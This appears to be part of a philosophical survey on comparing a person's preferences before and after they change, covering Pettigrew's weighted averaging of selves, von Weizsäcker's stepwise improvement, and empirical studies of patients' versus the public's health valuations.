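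Pettigrew adapts this method from Jacob Ross, who used it in 2006 to compare moral theories. Two theories about rights may disagree about how bad torture is but agree on the value of any outcome in which nobody's rights are violated. The method seems even more promising for comparing one person's utilities at two times, since most changes of preference leave many preferences as they were. For example, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more. But she will presumably like chocolate ice cream as much as she does now, and still prefer it to vanilla, so it may seem that we can use the two flavours as fixed points.

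Pettigrew argues that we can't set a common scale by finding outcomes whose utility stays the same through the change. A utility function scores complete outcomes, which cover everything Aneri cares about, including her job. He supposes that, on a common scale, she now values being a police officer at 3 and being a conservation officer at 5, but would value them at 10 and 1 after joining the police. Every complete outcome in which she is a police officer would then gain value, and every one in which she is a conservation officer would lose it.

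The score for just "eating chocolate ice cream", whatever her job, still depends on how she values the jobs, because the value of an incomplete outcome is an average over the complete ones, weighted by how likely she thinks they are. Suppose chocolate ice cream adds 1 to any outcome, and she now thinks the two jobs equally likely. Eating it is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 to her. Once she has joined the police, she knows which job she has, and eating it is worth 11. The value of the outcome has more than doubled, although the ice cream still adds only 1.

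Some gambles would keep their value. A gamble with a 4/11 chance of the police job and a 7/11 chance of the conservation job is worth 47/11 by both Aneri's old values and her new ones. Adding an ice cream to both outcomes makes it worth 58/11 by both. So there are two fixed points after all. But we could find them only because Pettigrew's numbers were already on a common scale, and Aneri can't recognise them just by noticing which of her tastes have stayed the same.

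### Fixed and matching intervals

Aneri can still say truthfully that her taste for ice cream hasn't changed. Pettigrew thinks she means that, all else equal, the difference between having chocolate and having vanilla is worth as much to her as before. A difference that stays fixed like this gives us a common unit. Suppose the woman far from home cares about gardens exactly as much as she used to, and having one adds 1 to any life by u_old and 3 by u_new. We should then divide u_new by 3, which lowers life B's utility from 9 to 3.

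But we still don't know the zero. Life B scores 3 + b, which is less than life A's 6 if b is 0 but more if b is 4. Utilitarians can often ignore the zero, because if the same people with the same preferences exist whatever we do, adding a constant to one person's utilities adds the same amount to every option and doesn't change the ranking. In the woman's case, however, the own-life rule uses u_new only for life B, so the constant changes only life B's score. This is why Pettigrew needs a zero as well as a unit when a choice affects which preferences someone will have.

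Pettigrew's "matching intervals solution" compares a change over time with a difference at one time. The woman might judge that the treatment raised the value of life B by as much as she used to prefer one life to another. Suppose a third life, halfway between A and B, scores 3.5 by u_old. If life B has risen by as much as life A used to exceed the third life, it has risen by 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 and now scores 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 on the old scale. If life A has fallen by as much as it used to exceed life B, it has fallen by 5 and now scores 1. These two judgements put all of u_new on the old scale, and life A before the treatment beats life B after it by 6 to 3.5.

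It also lets us state the own-life rule more simply in this case. Under the rule, life B is better only if the treatment raises its value by more than 5, the amount by which the woman used to prefer life A. So her family would need to know whether the treatment raises the value of staying away by more than that.

Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such judgements, because they only have to compare differences, not say how strong any desire is in absolute terms. This is an advantage over asking for a number, but one of the differences is between what something is worth to a person now and what it was worth to her before her values changed, so she still has to compare the strengths of desires she has at different times. Pettigrew doubts that he could imagine being a parent accurately enough to compare that life with his present one, and L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative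 Experience* that people can't do this. The same doubt applies to matching intervals if someone has to make the judgements before the change, and if she makes them afterwards she has to rely on memory. The treated woman might remember her old wish to go home as weaker than it was, and a doctor who can change what she wants might also be able to change what she remembers wanting. Researchers would have to study people who have changed to find out how well they remember and predict such things.

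### Approximate comparisons

We may not need an exact scale. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that many comparisons are obvious even though precise ones may be impossible. For example, someone who is healthy and safe is clearly better off than someone in a concentration camp. He thinks people also compare their own past and future selves all the time, as when someone says she enjoys playing the piano more than she did as a teenager, or decides whether to have therapy. When a treatment would change what a person wants, Pivato says we should directly compare how well off she would be with and without it, rather than judge it by her earlier or later preferences.

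He models this with a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Each option combines a state of mind with physical circumstances. In one of his examples, everyone's utilities have the same unit but may have different zeros. The possible error in comparing them grows with the psychological distance between two people, or between two selves. If the error could be at most 2 for the woman before and after her treatment, life B is better, because 9 is more than 6 + 2. If it could be as much as 4, neither life ranks above the other.

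In another example, the zeros are the same but the units may differ by some factor. Life B is better if the factor can be at most 1.4, since 1.4 × 6 = 8.4. If it could be as large as 2, the lives are again unranked. Dividing the new scores by 3 at the start required that the units could differ by a factor of 3, which this model allows only if the treatment changed her a great deal.

The model shows how much we have to know before we can rank the two lives, but we still have to find the limits on the error. Pivato supposes that these limits depend on psychological distance but doesn't say how to measure it. He also suggests asking a jury and ranking one life above another only if the jurors agree, but the jurors would have the same disagreements as Adler's spectators. When we can't rank the two lives, there may be a true ranking that we don't know, or there may be no fact about which life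 is better. If there is no fact, further research into the woman's desires would not help her family decide.

Approximate comparisons give her only limited protection from the doctor. If the comparison could be off by a factor of 2, he can't justify the treatment by raising life B's score to 9, but he can by raising it to 13. Whatever the limits are, a strong enough new wish will exceed them, unless strengthening the wish also increases the psychological distance enough to widen them.

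### Carrying preferences into a new description of the world

All these methods assume that u_old and u_new score the same outcomes. But someone whose preferences change may also start to distinguish between different outcomes. Suppose the woman used to distinguish only between living at home, which she scored at 6, and living away, which she scored at 1. After the treatment, she distinguishes between living among her family, among old friends who have emigrated, and among strangers. Her old function has no scores for these, so we can't yet compare it with the new one. The fixed-standard rule has the same problem, because it uses u_old to score outcomes it may not cover.

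Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to deal with this for artificial agents that replace their model of the world. It treats each model as a set of possible states, together with what the agent would observe in each state and where each action would lead. The method then looks for the match between the two models that comes closest to preserving the effects of actions and what the agent observes. A new state can match several old states with different probabilities. Its old utility is the average of the utilities of those old states, weighted by those probabilities.

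Suppose living among her family matches living at home with probability 0.9 and living away with probability 0.1. Its score is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. If living among emigrated friends matches living at home with probability 0.4 and living away with probability 0.6, its score is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. We can now use u_old to score lives the woman had never thought of separately.

These scores are still on the old scale. If we had first multiplied u_old by 10, all of them would be ten times as large, so the method alone doesn't let us compare them with u_new. It gives the two functions a shared list of outcomes, but we still need something like matching intervals to find a common unit and zero.

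The match can also be ambiguous. If two old states are mirror images, looking alike and responding to actions in corresponding ways, the method can't determine which of them a new state should match, even if the agent valued one and not the other. Because it matches states by how they look and behave, the method can also fail to account for what a person cared about. If someone built a replica of the woman's home city with the same streets and trains, the method could score living there as highly as living at home, even though she wanted to go back to the real city.

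## Combining earlier and later preferences

If u_old and u_new are on one scale, we can count both instead of choosing between them. Pettigrew treats someone whose values change as a kind of group made up of her past, present and future selves, and asks how such a group should decide. Under his rule, we first take a weighted average of the selves' utilities for each possible outcome. We then calculate each option's expected value using the person's current probabilities for the outcomes.

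For the woman far from home, let w be the weight on u_old and 1 − w the weight on u_new.

| Weight on u_old | Life A: home, preferences unchanged | Life B: away, preferences altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 7/12 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

With equal weights the treatment scores higher, and with a weight of 0.7 on her old preferences the move scores higher. The ranking changes at w = 7/12, where w is the weight on her old preferences. Life A scores 5 more than life B on u_old and 7 less on u_new, so the two lives tie when 5w = 7(1 − w).

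The second step takes probabilities into account. Suppose w is 0.7 and her family's attempt to move her has a 75 per cent chance of success. If it fails, she stays away and remains homesick, a life with a value of 0 on both functions. The attempt is then worth 0.75 × 4.8 = 3.6, still slightly more than the 3.4 for a treatment that is certain to work.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains that we can average desires over time but use only present beliefs because sensible present beliefs already take the beliefs of other selves into account. If the woman remembers that she once thought the move riskier, she can ask what she knew then and adjust her estimate. Her present desires don't adjust in this way, since she can know that the treatment would make her want to stay and still want to go home as much as before.

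### Why an average

Pettigrew's argument for averaging starts from Minimal Mutilation, the principle that a compromise should depart as little as possible from the attitudes it combines. For the woman, we can plot life A's score on the horizontal axis and life B's on the vertical axis. Her old preferences are then the point (6, 1) and her new ones the point (2, 9), and every weighted average lies on the line between them. A compromise of 6 for each life is not on the line, and it is 5 units from both sets of preferences. The equal average, (4, 5), is only about 4.5 units from both. For any compromise off the line, some point on the line is closer to both sets of preferences, so there seems to be no reason to leave the line.

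This depends on measuring closeness by distance between numbers, which a critic might reject. A theorem of Harsanyi's leads to the same conclusion without that measure. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives a short proof. If an overall ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and ranks two options equally whenever every member of the group does, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. If the ranking also favours any option that some members prefer and none oppose, we can make all the weights positive.

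Neither argument determines the weights, and the weights can't make up for an uncertain scale. If only the preferences fix the numbers, we may divide u_new by 3. The tipping point then falls from 7/12 to 7/22, and the move wins even with equal weights.

### Selves who exist in only one of the lives

The table includes u_new in life A's score, although the woman never has those preferences in life A. At equal weights, this lowers the score from 6 to 4. We could instead average only over the selves who exist in each life. Life A then scores 6 and life B still scores 5, so the move wins. The treatment wins only if the weight on u_old in life B is below 3/8.

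This version is more natural, but like the own-life rule, it needs a common zero as well as a common unit. It also gives the doctor a reason to act early. If the weights depend on how long each self lasts, u_old gets very little weight for a woman treated in childhood, and the result is close to the own-life rule.

The doctor can also overcome any fixed weight below 1 on u_old by making the new wish stronger, so a weighted average makes manipulation harder without removing the reward for it. With a weight of 0.7, he needs to raise life B's score from 9 to 14 if both functions count in both lives, and to 18 if only existing selves count.

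### Closeness and sacrifice

Pettigrew thinks rationality alone places few limits on the weights given to earlier and later selves, but some weights are more reasonable than others. He argues that selves who are psychologically closer to the present one should get more weight, following Parfit's view that psychological connections come in degrees. Fernando, for example, can bind himself to give part of his pension to charity. His retired self will not share all of his present memories and values, so on this view his present wish to give should count for more than what he will want in retirement.

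One reason for weighting closeness is to stop people abandoning their values whenever others would be slightly easier to satisfy. Aneri, for example, is choosing between police work and conservation work. Police work would fit the values she would acquire in the police very slightly better than conservation work fits the values she has now. Under the own-life rule, she should join the police for that small gain. If her present self gets extra weight, she can keep her values and take the conservation job.

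The woman gets less protection because her later self would be very close to her present one, with the same memories, friends and character. We might set w only slightly above a half, but the move wins only if w exceeds 7/12. Someone whom a treatment changed much more would get more protection, because their later self would be more distant.

Past selves get weight for a different reason, which is that the person may now be benefiting from sacrifices those selves made. Pettigrew calls this the Beneficiary Principle, and Burri notes that it covers only benefits the person receives justly. If the woman had gone without holidays for ten years to save for the journey home, and after her treatment spent the savings on a house where she is, her old wish would keep some weight. The principle would give no weight to a mere longing to go home, however strong.

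### Fernando and Fernanda

Burri argues that the rule still gives little guidance even with considerations like these. In Burri's version of the case, Fernando wants to give his money to charity now but will later want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Weighting closeness means he should give to charity, which seems right. Fernanda, by contrast, wants the portraits now and knows that she will prefer the charity when she retires. In her case, closeness favours the portraits. Burri thinks we could reasonably say that Fernanda's later values are morally better and deserve more weight.

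Pettigrew's rule allows this too, because it accepts any weights that add up to 1. Burri objects that people have to decide what matters before they can set the weights, and the formula then records that decision. The rule can still be used to check a choice, since one that fits no set of weights is worth reconsidering. This check would flag leaving the woman homesick and away from home, but it wouldn't help her family choose between the move and the treatment. Burri still recommends the book, doubting that any work in decision theory could do much better.

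A preference utilitarian can handle Fernanda's case more easily than Burri suggests. If the charity would satisfy strong preferences of people in need, those preferences count in the total however her earlier and later selves are weighted. But this works only because the choice affects other people. When a choice matters mainly to the person who changes, as in the woman's case, the answer depends on how those selves are weighted.

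### When the weights shift

Weighting preferences by closeness to the present self also makes the weights change over time. Suppose an emigrant gives 0.7 to her current preferences and 0.3 to the others, and has the same scores as the woman. In January she still longs for home, so she pays £50 to exchange next year's lease for a ticket. During the year she comes to love the place. By December the weights have swapped, so life at home scores 3.2 and life away scores 6.6, and she pays another £50 to change the ticket back into a lease. By following the rule both times, she has spent £100 to end up with the lease she started with.

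Arif Ahmed has objected to Parfit's defence of discounting the future. Pettigrew's reply to this kind of objection is that being open to exploitation does not make someone irrational. That seems fair for a person making her own choices. A couple who took turns deciding could lose money in the same way, and we wouldn't say either had reasoned badly.

Shifting weights are a more serious problem for a utilitarian, who wants one ranking of outcomes. A ranking based on closeness to the present changes depending on when we make it, as does Wei Dai's second sum, which covers whoever is alive when the decision is made. A utilitarian could avoid this by weighting each self by how long it lasts. If the woman has wanted to go home for 20 years and would be glad to stay for 30, w is 0.4, and the treatment scores higher, 5.8 to 3.6. These weights don't shift, but they favour any change that happens early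 and lasts.

### Requiring every self to agree

We could do without weights by using a unanimity rule, which ranks one outcome above another if and only if every self ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. Economists call this the Pareto criterion when they apply it to different people. It needs no common scale, since it uses only how each self orders the outcomes.

Under this rule, both the move and the treatment are better for the woman than leaving her homesick, but the rule does not rank the two, because her old preferences favour the move and her new ones favour the treatment. The rule avoids the circle that Bykvist found in Dominance, which compares options using a different pair of selves each time. If we use the same selves every time, and each ranks the options consistently, the comparisons they agree on can't form a circle.

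The drawback of this rule is that it gives every self a veto, even one that lasts only an afternoon. The more finely we divide a life into selves, the fewer outcomes we can rank. A utilitarian also has to weigh the woman's gain or loss against her brother's, which is impossible when the rule leaves her outcomes unranked. The rule is more plausible as a limit on what others may do to someone than as a measure of how well her life goes.

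### Scaling each self to the options available

Peitler and Schlag want a rule that respects unanimity and ranks all options. They apply it to people whose plans change over time, such as someone who always intends to start saving next month. Economists often judge such a person's choices by her long-run utility, which leaves out the extra importance she gives to the present. Peitler and Schlag show that judging by long-run utility can conflict with unanimity.

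Suppose someone counts a slice of cake tomorrow half as much as a slice today. She can have 3 slices today and 2 tomorrow, or 2 today and 4 tomorrow. Today she is indifferent, since 3 + 1 equals 2 + 2, and her long-run utility is also tied. But tomorrow she won't care how much cake she had today, and she will prefer 4 slices to 2. Her later self prefers the second plan and her earlier self is indifferent, so the second plan should rank higher.

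They propose applying the zero-one rule to each self, but only over the options actually available, and then adding up the results. They call this menu-contingent utilitarianism, the menu being the set of available options. An outcome nobody can bring about therefore has no effect on the scale. Provided there are enough conceivable alternatives, they prove that no other rule meets all of these conditions:

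- The overall ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- It respects unanimity.
- It treats all the selves alike.
- It ignores preferences about options that are not on the menu.
- Adding an option changes the ranking of the others only if the new option falls outside the range of the existing ones for at least one self.

The proof improves on simply choosing weights because it derives equal weights and a common scale from general conditions. But for the woman, the two lives tie at 1 each, as they did under the zero-one rule, and making the new wish stronger would still not help the doctor.

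He could still break the tie by adding a third option, such as moving her to a city even farther from home. This option scores −4 under her old preferences and 2 under her new ones, the same as going home, because she would then want to stay where she is.

| | Move home | Treatment | Farther city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old preferences, scaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New preferences, scaled | 0 | 1 | 0 |
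| Sum | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The treatment now wins because of an option that neither self would choose. Peitler and Schlag defend this dependence on the available options with an example from Amartya Sen, in which a guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. The example is convincing about manners, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. It is harder to see why offering the woman a worse place to live should make the treatment better for her. Their alternative rule scales utilities over all possible outcomes, available or not, but then someone has to decide which outcomes count as possible.

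Treating all the selves alike also means recommending that people consume more and more as life goes on. A slice of cake tomorrow pleases both tomorrow's self and today's, who looks forward to it, while a slice today pleases only today's self. Peitler and Schlag point out that this result assumes people don't care about their past consumption, and they leave open whether that is plausible.

Their proof also assumes a fixed list of selves. In the woman's case, the choice determines whether the self with the new preferences ever exists, so we would again have to decide whether that self counts when we score a life in which it never exists.

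### Judging one step at a time

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares changing preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. He suggests that we might still be able to use the rod if we knew how its length changed. In the simplest version of his theory, we judge each change in a person's situation by the preferences she has just before it. If she prefers the new situation to the old one, the change is an improvement. Her preferences then adjust, and we judge the next change by the adjusted ones.

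People whose preferences adapt may accept in small steps a change they would reject all at once. A villager who would hate to live in the capital might be happy to move to a market town, and after some years there she might want to move to the capital. Each move is an improvement by the preferences she has at the time, although by her original preferences the capital is worse than the village. If no series of improvements leads back to the village, von Weizsäcker thinks we can regard the capital as better in a certain sense.

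But some series do lead back. Suppose someone can live in Ayr, Bath or Cork, and her ranking depends on where she lives:

| Living in | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayr | Bath | Ayr | Cork |
| Bath | Cork | Bath | Ayr |
| Cork | Ayr | Cork | Bath |

She moves from Ayr to Bath, then to Cork, then back to Ayr, and each move is an improvement by the preferences she has when she makes it.

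A series of improvements can even leave someone with less of everything. Elster (1986), in *Self-Realization in Work and Politics*, refers to an extreme example from a 1971 article by von Weizsäcker, which shows how one can "Improve oneself to death". This might happen to someone who always craves what she has recently had less of. After a diet of mostly bread she values a glass of wine as much as five loaves, and after a diet of mostly wine she values a loaf as much as five glasses. She starts with 12 loaves and 4 glasses a week, and gladly exchanges them for 3 loaves and 9 glasses (worth 48 loaves to her, against 32). Once her tastes have changed, she gladly exchanges those for 7 loaves and 2 glasses (worth 37 glasses, against 24), which leaves her with less bread and less wine than she had at the start.

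To rule this out, von Weizsäcker assumes that preferences are adaptive. He uses the term more broadly than Elster does, to mean that someone who prefers a new situation before she is in it will still prefer it to the old one once she is used to it. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. The drinker violates this condition, because once she has mostly wine she would like her old diet back.

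The condition is not enough by itself, since the person who moves between Ayr, Bath and Cork satisfies it. Von Weizsäcker's theorem, which concerns goods whose quantities can vary continuously, therefore adds others. More of every good must always be better, slight changes must not reverse a clear preference, and the indifference curves for two different sets of tastes may cross only once. An indifference curve joins combinations of goods that someone likes equally. With more than two goods, the theorem needs a further condition. Under these conditions, improvements never run in a circle. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) also presents the converse, so that improvements avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. We can then give every combination of goods a fixed number that rises along any series of improvements.

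He offers a short, intuitive argument for this. Suppose we can measure utilities before and after a change on one scale, and any situation is best for someone when she is used to it. Each step raises her utility by her existing preferences, and getting used to the new situation can only raise it further, so her utility can't return to its starting level. The full proof doesn't need a common scale, but it covers only goods such as bread and wine, and the woman's two lives are more like Ayr and Bath than like those goods.

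### Objections to stepwise improvement

Von Weizsäcker rules out circles by assuming that people come to favour what they have. This is close to the tendency that Elster distrusts in the fox with the sour grapes, a connection von Weizsäcker (2005) acknowledges in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*. A housewife who has got used to very little may reject a course or a job that she would have loved after a year. Von Weizsäcker's rule judges the change by her preferences just before it, so it does not count the change as an improvement. In his defence, the rule does not imply that she is well off, and a series of smaller changes might still lead her to the job.

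A series of small changes can also lead people to preferences that someone else wants them to have. Suppose the doctor offers the woman the treatment in five doses. She would want £5,000 to accept them all at once. But each dose reduces her objection to the next, so she would take the first for £1,000 and the others for £800, £600, £400 and £200. She ends up with preferences that she would at first have refused to acquire for the £3,000 she receives in total. Yet each dose was an improvement according to the preferences she had just before it. The rule therefore protects her from a sudden change at that price but allows the same change in steps, which gives the doctor a reason to proceed gradually.

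Von Weizsäcker also relies on the assumption that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even though they know their preferences will change on the way, as long as they expect not to end up back where they started. He calls this the Improvement Axiom. Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds it plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but not for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. Each drink may be an improvement by the drinker's preferences at the time, yet many people would choose not to start drinking.

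Vanberg's other objection is that if the end of the series really is better, a planner might skip the steps and impose it at once, as when a parent makes a child practise the piano. The villager would end up in the capital against her will. Vanberg notes that we could instead let people choose, and then we wouldn't need to know which situation is truly better. A preference utilitarian can't settle for that, because the theory is supposed to rank the outcomes.

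### Knowing what a later self will value

Most of these rules require knowing preferences that a person doesn't have yet. Pettigrew came to the subject through his own long indecision about adopting a child. He has seen friends become parents and begin to value time with their child above time with their friends, without liking their friends any less. He thinks his values might change in the same way, but he can't tell by how much.

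L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. She argues that people who have never had a child can't know what being a parent is like, and therefore can't know how much they would value it. If Paul is right, they can't give their later preferences a value to use in the average.

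One reply is to treat the number as uncertain too. Suppose the woman doesn't know how highly she would rate life B after the treatment, but thinks 4 and 12 are equally likely. The expected figure is then 8. With equal weights, life B scores 4.5 and life A still scores 4, which favours the treatment. She only needs to know whether the expected figure is above 7, and she can estimate that without imagining her new life in detail. People who have had the treatment might help her do so.

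Paul objects that a person who makes such a choice by consulting statistics about others is not really deciding for herself. Sarah Moss objects that these statistics may not give her knowledge about her own case, much as someone can know that nearly all lottery tickets lose without knowing that her own will lose. Pettigrew defends his rule against both objections.

Paul's worry about authenticity matters most when people decide about their own lives. It matters less to a utilitarian who is comparing outcomes for other people and has to rely on evidence about them anyway. Moss's doubt applies in both cases, though a utilitarian choosing a policy for thousands of people can often use averages. The evidence would have to compare how strongly people want things after a change with how strongly they wanted other things before it. Reports that they are now content would not be enough.

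## What studies of people who have changed can measure

Suppose researchers ask the woman far from home to rate her satisfaction with her life from 0 to 10. She answers 4 before the treatment and 8 a year after it. Her answer could have risen for any of these reasons, or for several at once:

- Her life has got better by standards she held all along. Perhaps she has found a job she likes.
- Her view of what matters has changed, and she no longer minds living away.
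- She uses the scale differently. Perhaps she has met people in much worse situations, and now gives an 8 to a life she would once have given a 4.

Health researchers use the term "response shift" for changes in people's values, in their standards of measurement, or in how they interpret a question. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) object in *Are They Really That Happy?* that the term covers two very different kinds of change. In one, a person who becomes disabled comes to care less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits, and really is happier. In the other, a person feels no different but now interprets "70 out of 100" differently.

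Even if a person always uses the scale the same way, her ratings may not show how far her preferences are satisfied, because a preference can be frustrated without her knowing it. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, considers happiness surveys poor evidence of preference satisfaction.

### Patients' and the public's valuations

Health economists avoid part of this problem by asking people what they would give up. In a time trade-off, someone imagines living for ten years with an illness and says how many of those years she would give up to be healthy for the rest. If she would give up two, the illness scores 0.8, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. In a standard gamble, she says what risk of death she would accept for a cure, much as the traveller's choices between lotteries placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Some studies also use a visual analogue scale,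 on which she marks a point on a line.

The time trade-off and the standard gamble measure preferences, so they suit a preference utilitarian better than questions about satisfaction do. But both set the value of full health at 1 for everyone, so they cannot show whether falling ill has changed how much someone values a healthy year.

Many studies have put these questions to both patients and people without the illness. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) includes a meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout, first published in 2010, that combined 40 comparisons from 30 studies. On average, patients gave values a fifth of a standard deviation higher than people without the illness did. The difference was 0.05 with the time trade-off, 0.04 with the visual analogue scale, and not significant with the standard gamble.

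The averages understate the difference when patients value their own health. When both groups valued a written description of an illness, patients' values were higher by 0.14 standard deviations. When patients valued their own health, the gap was 0.67 standard deviations, though this is based on only six comparisons. In the three that used the time trade-off, the gap was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), equivalent to almost two and a half years out of ten. Peeters and Stiggelbout suggest that people may value a state more highly once it is theirs. The gap may also arise because patients know things about their own condition that the description leaves out.

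Later work has found a similar pattern for some illnesses. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, from 2019, compared about 200 patients with 221 members of the public, using the time trade-off and the same descriptions for both groups:

| | Patients | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease with fistulas | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Severe disease | 0.73 | 0.65 |
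| Mild disease with fistulas | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mild disease | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Pain seems to be an exception. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that pain patients gave pain lower values than other people did. They had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign, so others may underestimate it. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* mentions some evidence of a similar reversal for mental illness. We would not expect these exceptions if illness simply made people more generous with their scores.

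Researchers disagree about how general the difference is. An earlier meta-analysis found none, and in 2022 *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* reported that there was still no consensus. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that measurement methods produce most of the difference. The large gap for patients' own health seems too big to dismiss, but the evidence for it comes from few studies.

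### People who have lived both ways

One way to value a condition is to ask people who have lived both with and without it. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had been given a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons had since reversed the operation for 100 of them. The study also included 567 members of the public. Current patients, former patients and the public all valued life with a colostomy using the time trade-off.

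Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as the public did. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients did not remember their experience accurately and instead relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. If so, people who have lived in both conditions may judge them no better than people who have only imagined one of them.

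But a former patient's preferences could also have changed again, even if she remembers her experience perfectly. The time trade-off measures what she would sacrifice now, which may differ from what she would have sacrificed when she had the colostomy. Or she may never have adapted as fully as patients whose colostomies were permanent. Lacey and colleagues mention evidence that people adapt less to a disability when they expect to recover. The colostomy study compared different people, so it cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same patients before, during and after the colostomy.

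Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, report that current colostomy patients were in much the same mood as people without colostomies. Yet when these patients imagined having 120 months to live, they would have given up a median of 18 months to be rid of the colostomy. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys, although their moods are also close to normal. A study that measured only mood would therefore miss these strong preferences.

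The public's low valuations could still come from failing to foresee how well people adapt. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise in which people considered how their feelings about good and bad events in their past had faded. Afterwards, they expected a better quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But in a randomised experiment covering four health conditions, the exercise had no significant effect on how much people would sacrifice to avoid those conditions, as measured by either the time trade-off or the standard gamble. People seem to want to avoid disability for reasons besides the misery they expect.

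### Separating the causes of a changed report

To detect a change in how people use a scale, researchers often ask them to rate their past again by their present standards. Health researchers call this the then-test. Suppose the woman, who now rates her life an 8, rates her life before the treatment a 2, although she rated it a 4 at the time. On her present scale she has improved by 6 points, and the 2-point difference between her ratings of the past shows that she now rates more strictly.

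This assumes that she remembers correctly how satisfied she was. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* gives some reason for doubt. On seven of ten scales, the women recalled their earlier condition as worse than they had reported at the time. Their average score for physical functioning had been 79 out of 100, but their recalled scores averaged 67. The match was much closer in *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures*, where hip and knee patients recalled their health before surgery almost as they had reported it then. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, patients with spinal cord injuries tended to remember an improvement of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, although their ratings had fallen by 0.02. Each mismatch could reflect a memory error or a change in the standard patients used to rate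 themselves.

The then-test is also harder to interpret when values have changed. The woman may give her old life a 2 because she remembers being miserable, or because she now sees nothing in her home city worth missing. We cannot tell from her score whether she is recalling her old satisfaction or judging her old life by u_new.

A different method uses short descriptions of imaginary people, called vignettes. If two groups rate the same imaginary person's satisfaction differently, researchers attribute the difference to how each group uses the scale, and adjust the groups' ratings of their own lives accordingly. In *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, Harrison (2025) explains that the method assumes people understand the vignettes in the same way and rate strangers on the scale they use for themselves. A change of values threatens both assumptions. After her treatment, the woman might rate an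 imaginary emigrant as happier because she no longer thinks of living abroad as a loss. Questions about how bright a light is would avoid this problem, but people might use a brightness scale differently from a happiness scale.

Lacey and colleagues combined ratings with rankings. They recruited 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated the quality of life with each of 25 conditions, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, and could then revise the ranking their ratings produced. If patients only used the numbers more generously, they would rate every condition higher than other participants did but rank their own disease in the same place.

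Patients with lung disease and patients with diabetes each rated and ranked their own disease higher than people with neither disease did, but the groups' average ratings across all the conditions were about the same. Neither group of patients rated the other's disease unusually highly. People with neither disease rated the described lung condition 54 out of 100, while patients whose own illness resembled the description rated their lives 72. People with neither disease rated their own lives 83, so the patients were still worse off by their own account.

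This is good evidence against the idea that people came to use the scale differently, and rankings can be compared even if the groups' numbers mean different things. But it does not show whether people learned something or changed their values. A diabetic may rank diabetes higher because she has learned that injections hurt less than she expected, or because she has stopped caring about things that diabetes makes difficult. To tell these apart, researchers would need to give people the same full information before and after they fall ill, and ask them each time to rank the same lives. If the order still changed, their values probably changed.

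### Shifts in life-satisfaction scales

Economists face a similar problem with whole countries. Average reported life satisfaction has stayed roughly flat for decades in many countries where incomes have grown, a finding known as the Easterlin paradox. One explanation, the hedonic treadmill, is that people's aspirations rise with their incomes, so they end up no more satisfied. The other, called rescaling, is that people are more satisfied but rate their lives by a stricter standard.

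Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, use people's memories to estimate the effect rescaling would have. On a ladder from 0 to 10, Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964. But in 1964 they rated their lives of five years earlier at only 5.92, which Prati and Senik raise to 6.04 to allow for faulty memory. If 6.04 on the 1964 scale equals 6.58 on the 1959 scale, the scale has shifted by 0.54, and the 1964 average of 6.81 would be 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

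Repeating this up to 2008, they find that satisfaction roughly doubled if the whole scale shifted upwards, and rose to about two and a half times its starting level if only the top moved. The correction can also show a decline. Ukrainians reported the same average satisfaction in 2023, during the war, as in 2018, but the corrected figure fell by almost two steps.

The 0.12 comes from 1,647 Americans whom Prati and Senik interviewed twice, two weeks apart. To use it for longer periods, they must assume the average memory error does not grow with time. They tested this by asking 557 people in Britain to recall their income bracket, and found about the same average error after two years as after one. This is weak support, since people may remember their pay more reliably than their satisfaction. But the American figures still rise when Prati and Senik assume an error five times as large.

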